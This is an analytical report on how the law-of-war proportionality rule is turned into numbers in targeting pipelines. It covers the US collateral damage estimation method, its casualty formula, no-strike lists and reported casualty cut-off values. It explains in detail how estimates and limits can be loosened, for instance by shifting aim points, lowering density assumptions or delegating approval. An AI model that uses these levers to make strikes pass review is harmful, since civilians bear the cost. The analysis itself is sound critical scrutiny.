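# Proportionality limits in automated targeting: how they are turned into numbers and how they loosen

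## The proportionality rule and the stages of a targeting pipeline

The proportionality rule in the law of war forbids an attack on a military target when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Lawyers call harm to civilians or their property incidental when the attack is aimed at something else. Incidental harm can be lawful, so civilian deaths alone do not show that a strike broke the rule.

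Armed forces have turned this judgement into procedure. Staff estimate how many civilians a strike will kill or injure, standing orders set a number above which a more senior officer must approve the strike, and no-strike lists record schools, hospitals and other protected places. Software now does part of the work. Since 2017, for instance, the US military's Project Maven has used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Automated targeting usually means that programs find, rank or assess targets and people approve the strikes. A targeting pipeline is the whole chain of people and software, from the first sighting of a target to the review after the strike.

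### What the law compares

The standard text of the proportionality rule is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) bans any attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", civilian injuries or damage to civilian property, if that harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats the test twice, requiring people who plan or decide on an attack not to launch one that fails it, and requiring an attack to stop if it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the rule binds them as customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, found that state practice has established the rule in the same wording, both for wars between states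 and for other armed conflicts.

Distinction and precautions are separate duties from proportionality. Distinction, in Article 48, requires attackers to direct operations only against military objectives, and Article 50 adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Precautions, in Article 57, require planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise incidental harm. Gillard's Chatham House study, *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018), treats the three duties as separate steps that every attack has to pass, in whatever order a force takes them. An attack on a correctly identified commander can therefore be disproportionate. Even if the expected harm is proportionate, the attack is unlawful if the planners could feasibly have used a smaller bomb to the same effect and spared more people. *Law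 at the Speed of AI* (2026) restates the three duties for defence organisations that adopt AI, along with the duty to review the legality of each new weapon, means or method of warfare before using it.

The proportionality rule compares the harm the attacker expected with the advantage the attacker anticipated, based on the information reasonably available at the time. A reviewer may not substitute what everyone learned afterwards. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Later practice refers instead to a "reasonable commander". The standard also limits wilful ignorance, since a commander must make reasonable use of the available information.

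Military advantage must be concrete and direct, so political gains and damage to civilian morale do not count, but incidental harm can be indirect. In Gillard's example, an attack on a power station stops water purification, which leads to deaths from disease. If the attacker could reasonably foresee each step, those deaths count in the assessment, weighted by their likelihood.

The text does not define how much harm is excessive. Military manuals mostly offer extreme examples, such as bombing an isolated fuel tanker in the middle of a dense city (excessive) or an ammunition depot with one farmer ploughing beside it (not excessive). Experts disagree about harder cases. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a meeting of about 20 military, government and academic experts that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and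 Université Laval held in Quebec in June 2016. One scenario was a strike expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, along with two junior commanders and around 15 civilians. The expert who discussed it saw no clear answer. Most of the others thought the law could work while leaving commanders that margin. Gillard calls "excessive" "a wide but not indeterminate standard", which seems right because it rules out a good deal but leaves open a broad range of cases in between.

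### From detection to review

Forces divide the work differently, but a planned strike passes through roughly seven stages.

The first stage is detection, when a sensor, an analyst or a program picks out a vehicle, a building, a person or a pattern of behaviour. Image recognition is best suited to this stage. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that even this early, people have to read the output in context, weighing the threat detected against the risks of the proposed response.

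Identification establishes what a possible target is. Software can attach an identification score, a number for how strongly the data suggest a target. Positive identification is the further finding, to whatever certainty the force requires, that this is the lawful target the attacker means to hit. Moving from a score to that finding requires judgement. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of "certain enough" and argue that the tolerable doubt depends on the situation. They write their argument as formulae but warn against using them to mechanise decisions. Faked images make identification harder, and *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) treats the authenticity of imagery as part of the duty to verify.

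At the nomination stage, someone proposes a target and makes a case for its military value. Programs that generate or rank candidate targets are used here, and they largely determine how many files reach the people at later stages.

The next stage is the casualty estimate, the number of civilians whom planners expect the strike to kill or injure. Planners consider the munition, the place, the time of day and how crowded the area is, often using software. In the US system, estimation starts when staff develop the target and continues until the strike. According to Gisel, commanders understand that the estimate is a statistical tool for the civilian harm side of the balance and that it does not assess proportionality.

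That assessment is made at the approval stage, when a commander, usually with a legal adviser, compares the estimate with the anticipated advantage and decides. The Quebec experts noticed that US forces tend to make the comparison at the end, after taking all precautions, while some European forces make it early and then repeat it. Some of the experts worried that the US sequence makes it easy to judge an attack proportionate merely because the staff have done everything feasible to reduce the harm. Approval is still formally a human decision, though researchers have begun to simulate sharing it with AI. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) models an operator and an AI agent carrying out the proportionality assessment together. The balance they reached was lawful at first, but under high uncertainty the military advantage fell below zero while the expected harm stayed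 high. This result depends on parameters that the researchers chose, so it is not evidence about any fielded system.

The next stage is the strike, when the duty to cancel or suspend still applies. A pilot who finds more civilians than expected has to reconsider. But pilots today often do not see the target, as the experts pointed out, and their bombs go to preprogrammed coordinates. Carrying out the duty then depends on whoever is still watching the target. For targets of opportunity, all of these stages take place within minutes, and each relies on less intelligence.

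In the last stage, review, staff assess what the strike did. If the results keep differing from the estimates, they should correct the estimates for later strikes.

Software is thus used mostly in the first three stages and helps with the arithmetic in the fourth. The legal test applies at the fifth, where a person receives the output of the earlier stages.

### Three ways to build the limit in

A designer can build the proportionality rule into this chain in one of three forms, which work very differently under pressure.

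A side-constraint is a limit that nobody may trade against the goal. A no-strike list imposes this kind of limit. As long as a hospital is on the list, its military value is irrelevant, and only a formal change of status can make it a permissible target. Some policies have protected civilians almost as strictly. NATO described its standard in the Libya campaign as a "zero expectation" of civilian death or injury, and stressed that this was stricter than the law required.

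*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) explains why computer scientists have long found constraints attractive: if a program satisfies a constraint, it is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. The same survey doubted that proportionality could be written as a constraint, and judged that no ethical governor then known (a module that vets a weapon's actions before it takes them) could work out whether a response was proportional. More capable software may make that inference easier, but the law would still supply no agreed line to encode. Constraints can also have exceptions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a proof that an agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical, unless it has no ethical plan to choose. In targeting, holding fire is nearly always possible, so a designer would have to decide whether it counts as a plan.

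The second form is a threshold above which the decision goes to a more senior commander. Militaries call this number a cut-off value, and US documents call it the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. A local commander may approve strikes below it. The Quebec experts listed several benefits of moving a decision up: more experience, more legal and technical staff, distance from the fighting, and less temptation to go ahead merely because a team has spent weeks tracking someone. Others replied that a senior officer has to apply the same undefined word, "excessive", as a junior one.

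A cut-off value does not rule out any strike, and it cannot serve as the legal test. If the cut-off is ten expected civilian deaths, a strike on one easily replaced fighter that is expected to kill eight civilians is below it but may well be excessive. A strike expected to kill twelve may be lawful if the target is the headquarters directing an offensive. The cut-off measures only expected civilian harm, but proportionality compares that harm with military advantage, which varies with the circumstances. Destroying an identical tank can be worth much more in one conflict than in another. Wright (2012), in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, cites a Harvard group of experts on air and missile warfare for the point that a rule requiring higher approval above a certain level of harm neither replaces the proportionality assessment nor makes an attack lawful.

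In the third form, expected harm is a cost inside an objective. If A is the weight of the military advantage and H the weight of the civilian harm, the system looks for the strike with the highest value of

A − λH

where λ is the rate at which it exchanges one for the other. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) gives a relative of this design, in which a simulated autonomous weapon scores each option on force protection and on proportionality and derives the weights for the two by itself. Whoever or whatever sets the weights has fixed the exchange rate that the treaty leaves to judgement. Any amount of harm becomes acceptable if A is large enough. And an optimiser that must pick something will pick the least bad strike, even when every strike on offer is excessive.

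The legal rule shares features with two of these forms. Like a cost, it weighs harm against advantage, but it counts only the advantage of the same attack. If the harm is excessive, the attack is prohibited, and no gain elsewhere can justify it. The best-known early governor, by Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, combined forms in a fixed order. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how the program checked prohibitions first and, only if none applied, searched for the weapon, targeting pattern and release point most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

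### The dispute over numbers

Wright's case for common scales began at a training course in April 2007. Before deploying to Iraq as a military legal adviser, Wright asked a panel of three specialists whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was "clearly unreasonable" or just "unreasonable". If advisers disagree this much, the protection civilians receive depends on which adviser is on duty.

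Wright therefore proposed that forces grade both advantage and harm as marginal, moderate or substantial and read the result from a grid. On this grid, an attack with moderate advantage is proportionate if the harm is moderate and excessive if the harm is substantial. Where both are substantial, the grid has a question mark, and Wright would resolve the doubt in favor of the civilians. Wright suggested, as sample figures, that zero or one expected casualty might be marginal, two to four moderate, and five or more substantial. Some armed forces have used such grids for years, a few of them with numbers instead of words. The grids make decisions more consistent and leave a record that a reviewer can later compare with what happened.

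Wright's own worked example shows the weakness of these grades. Enemy troops hold a bridge beside an apartment building, and planners expect an air strike to kill or seriously wound between four and nine residents. Under the sample figures, four casualties count as moderate harm and nine as substantial. If the military advantage is also moderate, the strike is proportionate at the low end of the estimate and excessive at the high end. The top grade is also so broad that it covers both five deaths and five hundred.

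Gillard accepts that estimation procedures and matrices promote objectivity and consistency, and recommends that forces develop them. But these tools leave open whether the harm is excessive, which no mechanical formula can decide. Wright agrees that there can be no bright-line rule, so their positions are closer than they first appear. The remaining dispute is about how people behave once a number exists. One expert in Quebec warned that commanders may come to look only at whether someone has ticked the boxes on a checklist. Most of the others thought the benefits outweighed the risk, provided that the tools support a decision and do not replace it. A number meant as a trigger can easily be treated as permission, even on paper. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models, adopts the US cut-off value to set "thresholds for acceptable civilian harm". Doctrine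 cannot show whether officers do the same in practice.

### Five routes of erosion

A limit has eroded if it stops fewer harmful strikes than it used to, whether or not its wording has changed. This can happen in five ways.

1. Commanders raise the number. A cut-off value is an order, and another order can change it overnight. The experts in 2016 described a fall in recent conflicts from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero; the limit of 20 civilians reported from Gaza after October 2023 went the other way.

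2. Commanders delegate approval downward. The number stays where it was, but a more junior officer may now exceed it, with fewer advisers and less distance from the fight.

3. Planners lower the estimate by assumption. They may assume that a building is empty at night, or narrow the group of people who count. Gillard sets out three competing views of when members of an armed group cease to be civilians, and under the broadest of them more of the dead drop out of the calculation altogether. The recorded figure falls although the same people are in the building.

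4. Strikes multiply without a cumulative cap, meaning a limit on the civilians endangered by all strikes in a period. A hundred strikes with three expected deaths each come to 300, and a thousand come to 3,000, with every one of them under a cut-off of five. The law offers little help. In 2000 the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested, in the Kupreškić case, that a run of attacks in the grey zone might be unlawful in sum, but Gillard finds little if any support for that view and would ask instead whether the attacker took proper precautions. Software designs have the same gap. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) observes that ethical governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes a running measure of accumulated deviation.

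5. Forces remove checks or go around them. They can drop the second analyst, the legal adviser or the last look before impact. In coalitions, Gisel reports, a state with no cut-off procedure has sometimes flown the mission in place of one that would have needed higher approval. Removing the review afterwards does slower damage, because staff who never compare their estimates with the dead have no reason to correct them.

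## The United States method for estimating civilian casualties, 2015

The most detailed public account of how an armed force estimates civilian casualties is a US military order of December 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B). It applies to the Joint Staff, the armed services and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. Its distribution notice barred public release, but the Defense Department later released it under freedom of information law. An earlier edition, issued in 2009 under the same title, had replaced two 2007 documents, one on estimating casualties and one on no-strike policy. The 2015 revision added lessons from the campaigns in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

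The instruction contains a limit by number, the cut-off value, and a limit by category, the no-strike list. Combatant commanders must use the estimation method when they evaluate proportionality, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that other factors, such as the aims of the operation or the risk to friendly forces, may outweigh the estimate.

### The five questions

The method rests on five questions that somebody has to answer before any strike:

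1. Has the force positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings, human shields or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Can a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian and noncombatant casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Are those effects excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does the decision have to go to the next level of command?

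The first step is positive identification of the target, and the process stops without it. The analyst who estimates casualties only confirms that someone else has made the identification. The 2015 revision reworded the question about identification to make this clear.

At the third question, planners take the mission as given and look for a less harmful way to hit the target. They ask whether the strike is worth the harm only at the fifth question. This order worried some of the Quebec experts.

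The fifth question combines the proportionality rule with an administrative test of whether the decision has to go to a higher level of command. That depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern the use of force in a particular operation. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff explain the casualty calculation later in the instruction, they repeat only the part of the question about the level of command. They restate the proportionality rule in full shortly afterwards, so the omission is weak evidence that they meant to drop it.

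### How the five levels work

Analysts answer the questions by working through up to five levels of increasing detail. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and check it for "collateral objects", meaning civilian buildings, vehicles and other property that do not support the enemy's fighting capability. If they find none, the result is "low" and they stop. Otherwise the result is "high" and they go on to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon allow a smaller hazard area.

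At level 1 the area is large enough to cover the effects of nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory. At level 2 the analysts consider only precision-guided weapons, and at level 3 they consider a particular weapon. At level 4 they also account for how well nearby buildings withstand blast. Level 5 is the only level at which they estimate a number of people, and the only one that can end in a final result of "high".

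A "low" result holds only under the restrictions used to reach it. If a target passes at level 3 with one type of bomb, the commander cannot switch to a larger one without a new analysis. Analysts begin with the loosest conditions because each added restriction raises the risk that the attack will fail or expose the attacking force. They stop at the least restricted option that passes, even though a more restricted one might cause less harm. The instruction separately requires everyone involved to take all feasible precautions, so a commander who stops at the first "low" has not necessarily met the legal duty to minimise harm.

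People can still be hurt when the estimate is "low". Up to level 3, the hazard area ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the limit is based on buildings instead of people and is set at less than 1 percent structural damage from blast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff justify the change by assuming that civilians will be indoors, because nobody can predict where people in the street will be. They acknowledge that debris thrown by the blast has been a significant danger in actual operations and that its effects have not yet been characterised.

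A strike that passes at level 4 or below has no casualty estimate, so nobody can compare it with a cut-off value. If a reviewer later finds that the strike killed ten people, they can compare that number only with the word "low".

Some targets must go to level 5 regardless of the results at earlier levels. These include dual-use targets, which serve both military and civilian purposes, as a power station can. Level 5 is also required if there are human shields whom planners cannot protect by other means, if the attack could release toxic material, or if an outdoor gathering place lies within the level 3 hazard area.

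### The casualty formula

At level 5 the analyst fills in a worksheet with one line for each affected building or outdoor area. For a building, the length times the width times the number of floors gives the total floor area. The analyst then estimates what fraction of it lies inside the hazard area, to the nearest 5 percent. The casualty estimate for the building is

(affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

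Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. The analyst takes it from a table that lists about 30 kinds of place, such as apartment buildings, schools, hospitals and restaurants, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The table is blank in the released document. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the figures, and each combatant command is responsible for those in its own region. The figures start from standard maximum densities and reflect local habits, but a command may replace them with its own intelligence about who is in a building and when.

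The casualty factor is the fraction of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people outdoors. For people in a building, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half. For a dual-use target, it is always 1.0.

The analyst adds up the lines, adds any human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies predict from floods or toxic clouds, and rounds up to the next whole number. The total includes people injured as well as people killed.

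The total depends partly on rules about who counts, which apply before any multiplication. Civilians whom the enemy has forced or tricked into acting as human shields count, and so do shields whose status is unknown. Voluntary shields do not, because the United States treats them as taking part in hostilities. Everyone inside a dual-use target counts as a civilian or noncombatant unless intelligence is more specific. These defaults protect civilians in uncertain cases, but planners can remove people from the count if they have, or believe they have, better information.

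The last step is to compare the total with the cut-off value. If any of the day, night or special-event figures is at or below the cut-off, the result is "low", restricted to the hours when that holds. If all of them are above it, the result is "high", and the strike needs the approval of the Defense Secretary or the President unless they have delegated that authority. The instruction contains no cut-off value, and the value differed from war to war because the Defense Secretary or the President sets it in the rules for each operation. Combatant commanders may set their own if neither has done so.

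### A worked example

Suppose a four-story apartment building, 100 feet long and 50 feet wide, stands beside a military target. Its total floor area is 20,000 square feet. Half of the building lies within the hazard area, so the affected floor area is 10,000 square feet. This example uses invented densities of 2 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 0.8 by day, which put 40 people in the whole building at night and 16 by day. The casualty factor is 1.0 because part of the building is within the inner half of the hazard radius.

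Night: 10 × 2 × 1.0 = 20

Day: 10 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 8

With a cut-off value of 10, the night figure is too high but the day figure is acceptable. The analyst records the result as "low" with the restriction "day attack only", and the strike does not have to be referred to Washington. The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Change | Night estimate | Day estimate | Result |
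|---|---|---|---|
| None (cut-off 10) | 20 | 8 | Low, day attack only |
| Casualty factor 0.25 | 5 | 2 | Low at any hour |
| A quarter of the building affected | 10 | 4 | Low at any hour |
| 65 percent of the building affected | 26 | 11 | High |
| Night density of 1 | 10 | 8 | Low at any hour |
| Day density of 1.2 | 20 | 12 | High |
| Cut-off of 20 | 20 | 8 | Low at any hour |
| Cut-off of 5 | 20 | 8 | High |

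The casualty factor has the largest effect for the smallest physical change. If planners move the aim point a few feet, just far enough that no corner of the building remains in the inner half of the hazard radius, the factor for all the affected floors drops from 1.0 to 0.25, and the night estimate falls from 20 to about 5. Moving the aim point is a legitimate way to protect the residents, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend considering it before level 5. But the estimate falls by three quarters in one step even though the danger to the residents declines gradually with distance.

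Analysts estimate the fraction affected partly by eye. If an analyst judges that 60 percent of the building lies in the hazard area, the day estimate is 10 and the strike passes, but a judgment of 65 percent raises the estimate to 11 and sends the strike to the Defense Secretary. Analysts may also leave out a building if they find that a wall, another structure or thick vegetation shields it from the weapon.

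Population density is the easiest input to change without changing the attack itself. If planners halve the night figure because they believe that half the residents have left, the strike becomes permissible at any hour without higher approval. They may be right, and the method allows them to adjust the figure using current intelligence. But the casualty estimate is the same whether they watched people leave or inferred it from a general evacuation order, as Israeli planners reportedly did when they scaled down population figures in Gaza. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider a refined estimate valid only as long as the force maintains positive identification and keeps its information about the residents' movements up to date.

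If the cut-off is raised to 20, the night strike becomes "low" even though the building, the weapon and the residents have not changed. At level 5, then, "low" is relative to a cut-off set by order, and a reader who does not know the cut-off cannot tell how many people a "low" strike is expected to hurt. This terminology makes it easier to treat the number as permission, and so do parts of the instruction. Under it, the commander uses the estimate to determine, within the rules of engagement, whether to attack and who may approve the attack, and the cut-off value is called the "primary decision aid". Elsewhere, in guidance on cyber operations and similar means, the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that estimating damage is separate from analysing proportionality, but an officer who read only the casualty worksheet could easily miss this.

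The worksheet adds up the expected casualties in the buildings around one target, so a second apartment block with 3 expected casualties by day would raise the total to 11 and change the result to "high". But the method does not add up the estimates for different targets, so it has no cumulative cap.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a procedure that analysts could repeat quickly, with or without an automated tool. The calculation multiplies three numbers, so software can produce estimates as fast as other programs produce targets, but finding out how many people are in a building still takes as long as it did before.

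### What the estimate leaves out

The method does not account for civilians whose presence planners cannot predict, such as people who happen to drive or walk past. Analysts are expected to study daily routines and include predictable gatherings, such as rush-hour traffic or the crowd at a football match, in the level 5 estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff regard the exclusion of chance passers-by as a limit on what anyone can know, which is reasonable for one strike. Over hundreds of strikes in a city, though, some passers-by will almost certainly be present, and the estimates will not include them.

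The method also excludes weapon malfunctions. It assumes that guidance systems work as designed and that crews deliver the weapon as planned. It leaves out secondary explosions too, such as when a bomb sets off ammunition or fuel stored at the target. The size of these explosions is hard to predict, but they endanger people who live around arms stores, which are typical military targets. Commanders have to consider that risk separately.

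Tank guns, machine guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres are exempt from this estimate because the danger comes more from where the rounds land than from the explosion of each one. The law of war still applies to their use. In self-defence, the method does not limit a commander's right to respond, and it may not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

When time is short, forces can use a "field" estimate, which an air controller, a forward observer or the aircrew usually gives by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method and say it creates more risk. They want a certified analyst in the chain of approval and a record for later review. The images behind a formal estimate should be no more than 90 days old, but a commander may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target.

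Other features raise the estimates. The hazard distances assume the least accurate guidance system for each precision weapon, the tables round distances up, and the standard densities are maximums. Estimates can therefore be too high for some strikes and too low for others. Readers cannot tell from the instruction which error is more common, because that depends on how often streets are busy, weapons fail and buildings stand half empty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that the values are not "ground truth" and say that level 5 estimates must "never be portrayed as a precise 'casualty count'".

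The most important caveat is in a footnote to the question about positive identification, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that experience from operations indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. They give no figures and do not explain what they count as an incident, so the claim is imprecise, and most incidents need not mean most deaths. Still, it is the judgement of the institution that runs the method, and the method cannot detect this error. Planners assume that the people inside a target are combatants and leave them off the worksheet, unless the target is dual-use or has human shields. If a supposed command post is really a family home standing alone, the analyst can follow every step correctly, find no civilian buildings nearby and report "low" at level 1.

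### The no-strike list

Staff build a no-strike list by searching a national intelligence database in which every facility has a code for its function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity. Category I includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, museums, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II includes homes, hotels, markets, stadiums, power stations, banks, and food stores.

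The law of war requires every command to run the core search, which covers most of Category I and little of Category II. The search does not include housing, so homes do not appear on the list unless a command chooses to add them. Homes are still protected, and analysts must treat those near a target as collateral objects, but the main numerical safeguard for people who live near a target is the casualty estimate.

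Adding a site to the list is deliberately easier than removing one. A command may list an at-risk site before anyone has verified it. The combatant commander or a designated representative must approve a removal, and staff must record the time and the reason. Sites are usually removed because of military use. A school loses its protection if fighters store weapons in it. A hospital used for military purposes generally keeps its protection until the attacker has given a warning and the other side has ignored it.

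The database keeps the civilian code of such a place and adds a "hostile" code. While the hostile code remains, the command has the option of attacking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend reviewing the intelligence periodically. If the place shows no sign of returning to its original function within 12 months, they advise removing the civilian entry and leaving only the military target. A search for protected sites will then no longer find the place, even if it is, for example, a school that later reopens. The responsible intelligence centre is supposed to keep the deleted entry under review.

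A force may attack a listed place without first formally removing it from the list if intelligence confirms its military use and the need is urgent, or if troops are under fire from it. Both exceptions are understandable, but they apply when there is least time to discover a mistake.

Once a place is on the list, the ban on striking it is not weighed against military value, but the command may consider that value earlier, when it decides whether to list the place. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the decision to list even a Category I site may depend on dual use and on whether the military advantage "outweighs relevant LOW [law of war] and policy concerns". That wording is looser than the law, under which a civilian building becomes a target through its military role, not merely because destroying it would be useful.

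The list also protects places only from deliberate attack. A force may bomb a lawful target next to a listed school, and the school is then counted in the estimate as a collateral object. Protection also depends on the quality of the data. The Defense Intelligence Agency checks the entries for faults such as duplicate names and coordinates that mark only the centre of a city. Without a better guide to where to look first, staff start with the national capital and work down through smaller cities, leaving places with under 20,000 people until last.

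### The French method and later US versions

France uses nearly the same procedure. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a manual from the French armed forces' doctrine centre (CICDE), is fully interoperable with the US and NATO method and has the same five levels. It also cannot account for civilians who appear unexpectedly. It is somewhat more protective of human shields. Like the US method, it excludes voluntary shields who take a direct part in hostilities from the estimate, but it still counts civilians who gather at a site to discourage an attack without blocking the opposing forces.

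The French (CICDE) manual differs from the US instruction mainly in assigning each level its own decision-making echelon, so a strike that fails the test at level 2 moves to a more senior authority as well as to a more detailed analysis. The US instruction fixes the point of referral through the cut-off value at level 5 and leaves the lower levels to the rules of engagement. The French defence staff also decides how much risk civilians may face at levels 1 to 4. The manual gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples and allows the figure to vary between theatres of operations. This figure makes the choice of acceptable risk more visible than the US thresholds do, but an order can change it too. At level 5, according to the manual, the risk is no longer constant and the strike will cause collateral damage. The manual describes the method as a decision aid that neither authorises nor prohibits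 an attack.

At least one later US version exists. The trade newspaper Defense Daily identifies it as CJCSI 3160.01C and reports that it is classified. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used it in the campaign against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. Little of its content is public. The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, so at least the final step of the 2015 procedure has changed, but outsiders cannot check whether the casualty factors or the exclusions are still the same.

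According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon maintains that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Larry Lewis, a researcher who has long studied civilian casualties in US operations, doubts that this is enough. He told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ, and that statistics on how well the estimates perform are practical and necessary. The newspaper found that apparently no one checked the estimates against the number of people who died. It also carried the argument that such a check could benefit commanders. If the estimates are too high, correcting them would free forces from false concern about civilian casualties, and if they are too low, recalibration would fix the error.

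The 2015 text partly supports Lewis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff draw on combat observations for their weapons data and define a "collateral damage assessment" as a judgement of the actual harm after a strike. But the instruction contains no procedure for comparing that assessment with the casualty estimate, and no rule for changing a density or a casualty factor when the two differ.

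## Casualty cut-off values in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and their removal in 2018

US leaders wrote cut-off values into the orders for each operation and did not publish them, so all the figures below come from the press, most of them from two articles. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) relied on current and former officials who spoke anonymously. The second, in Defense Daily, was a later on-the-record interview with Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who had been deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the US-led task force fighting the Islamic State group.

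| Operation | Reported cut-off value | Who set it | Who could approve strikes | Press source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Apparently Central Command and the President | Not reported | Defense Daily |
| Troop surge in Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Not reported | Not reported | Military Times, one anonymous former officer |
| Troop surge in Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Not reported | Not reported | Military Times, the same officer |
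| Iraq and Syria, until the end of 2016 | 0 for most targets | Not reported | Above zero, more senior commanders case by case | Defense Daily, partly from Gersten |
| Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | Up to 10 in several areas, 10 or more in parts of Ramadi | Not reported | The task force commander, with the White House for the riskiest strikes | Military Times, anonymous officials |

The gaps in the fourth column make the numbers hard to interpret, because a value of 26 is a much looser limit if a colonel may use it than if it is reserved for the general commanding the war.

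The numbers do not form a clear trend either, because some were ceilings for particular targets and others were defaults. The last two rows overlap in time and seem to conflict, but both can be right if zero remained the default while commanders granted more and more exceptions. One official told Military Times that an exception allowing a higher value might cover an area as small as a city block, and that permission to strike there might last only hours.

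Cut-off values also varied with the target. Gersten said that the cut-off for Osama bin Laden would have been 30, while for a low-level commander it was typically zero. The former officer who supplied the figures for 2007 and 2010 said that the calculation depended on the target's strategic value and the local population's sensitivity to foreign troops. Such a sliding scale builds military advantage into the number, so whoever sets it does part of the proportionality assessment for a whole class of targets before anyone knows the circumstances of a particular strike.

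### Why the military wanted a number

Gersten traces the cut-off value to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. On 7 October 2001 an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car in Kandahar. The general in charge of the air campaign wanted to fire, but a lawyer at the Florida headquarters of Central Command, which ran the war, objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten, then a major and head of the Predator operations cell, insisted they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

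Gersten told Defense Daily that before 2001 proportionality was largely a judgement call for the commander, and sometimes for the pilot or the tank crew. Drones gave people more time before a strike and showed the same picture in several headquarters, so more people joined the discussion. Some months after the failure to kill Omar, Central Command held a conference to agree on a "predetermined set of numbers". If the value was six and four people stood near the target, the commander could go ahead and the lawyers would have to stand down. The limit of 30 for the invasion of Iraq came from that effort, and the term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" was in use by 2011.

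This is one participant's recollection, two decades old, from someone who plainly thought the lawyers had too much influence. If it is accurate, though, the number was a permission from the beginning. It was also an odd response to the dispute in Kandahar, which was about who the four people were, because a cut-off of six would have made their identity irrelevant. Gersten was critical of the result and called it a fallacy to think that a number could account for the confusion and time pressure of combat.

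### How delegation loosens a limit

A cut-off value restrains a commander in two ways. Someone more senior may refuse to approve a strike whose expected casualties exceed it, and the staff may redesign the strike to avoid the trouble of asking. Both effects depend on who receives the request and how that person usually answers.

Suppose the cut-off is ten and staff propose 100 strikes, each with a casualty estimate of 14. If the higher headquarters refuses a quarter of them, the cut-off stops 25 strikes. If it approves them all, the cut-off stops none, apart from any that staff dropped or changed to avoid asking. If a new order lets the local commander approve estimates up to 15, the strikes no longer need the higher headquarters' approval. The orders could still list a cut-off of ten in all three cases.

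The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine publication *Joint Targeting* (2013) recommended that, for targets requiring an immediate response, the command post with the best information and direct contact with the crews should have the authority to attack. It added that delegating authority to subordinate posts can speed up an attack. This guidance mattered a great deal in Iraq and Syria because the vast majority of strikes there were dynamic, meaning that forces found the target too late for the normal planning cycle. *Joint Targeting* also accepts that a commander may tolerate more risk to civilians in a major war than in a limited operation.

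According to Military Times, the Pentagon gave Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland more authority in the autumn of 2015 to approve strikes with a higher risk of killing civilians. Central Command had decided on these strikes until then, and MacFarland had taken command of the war in September. Officials defended the change by saying that fleeting targets escape while commanders wait for approval. They also said that the Pentagon had previously allowed civilian casualties only in very limited cases, but that several areas now had an allowance of up to ten. Because the Pentagon raised the allowance and delegated approval at about the same time, the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

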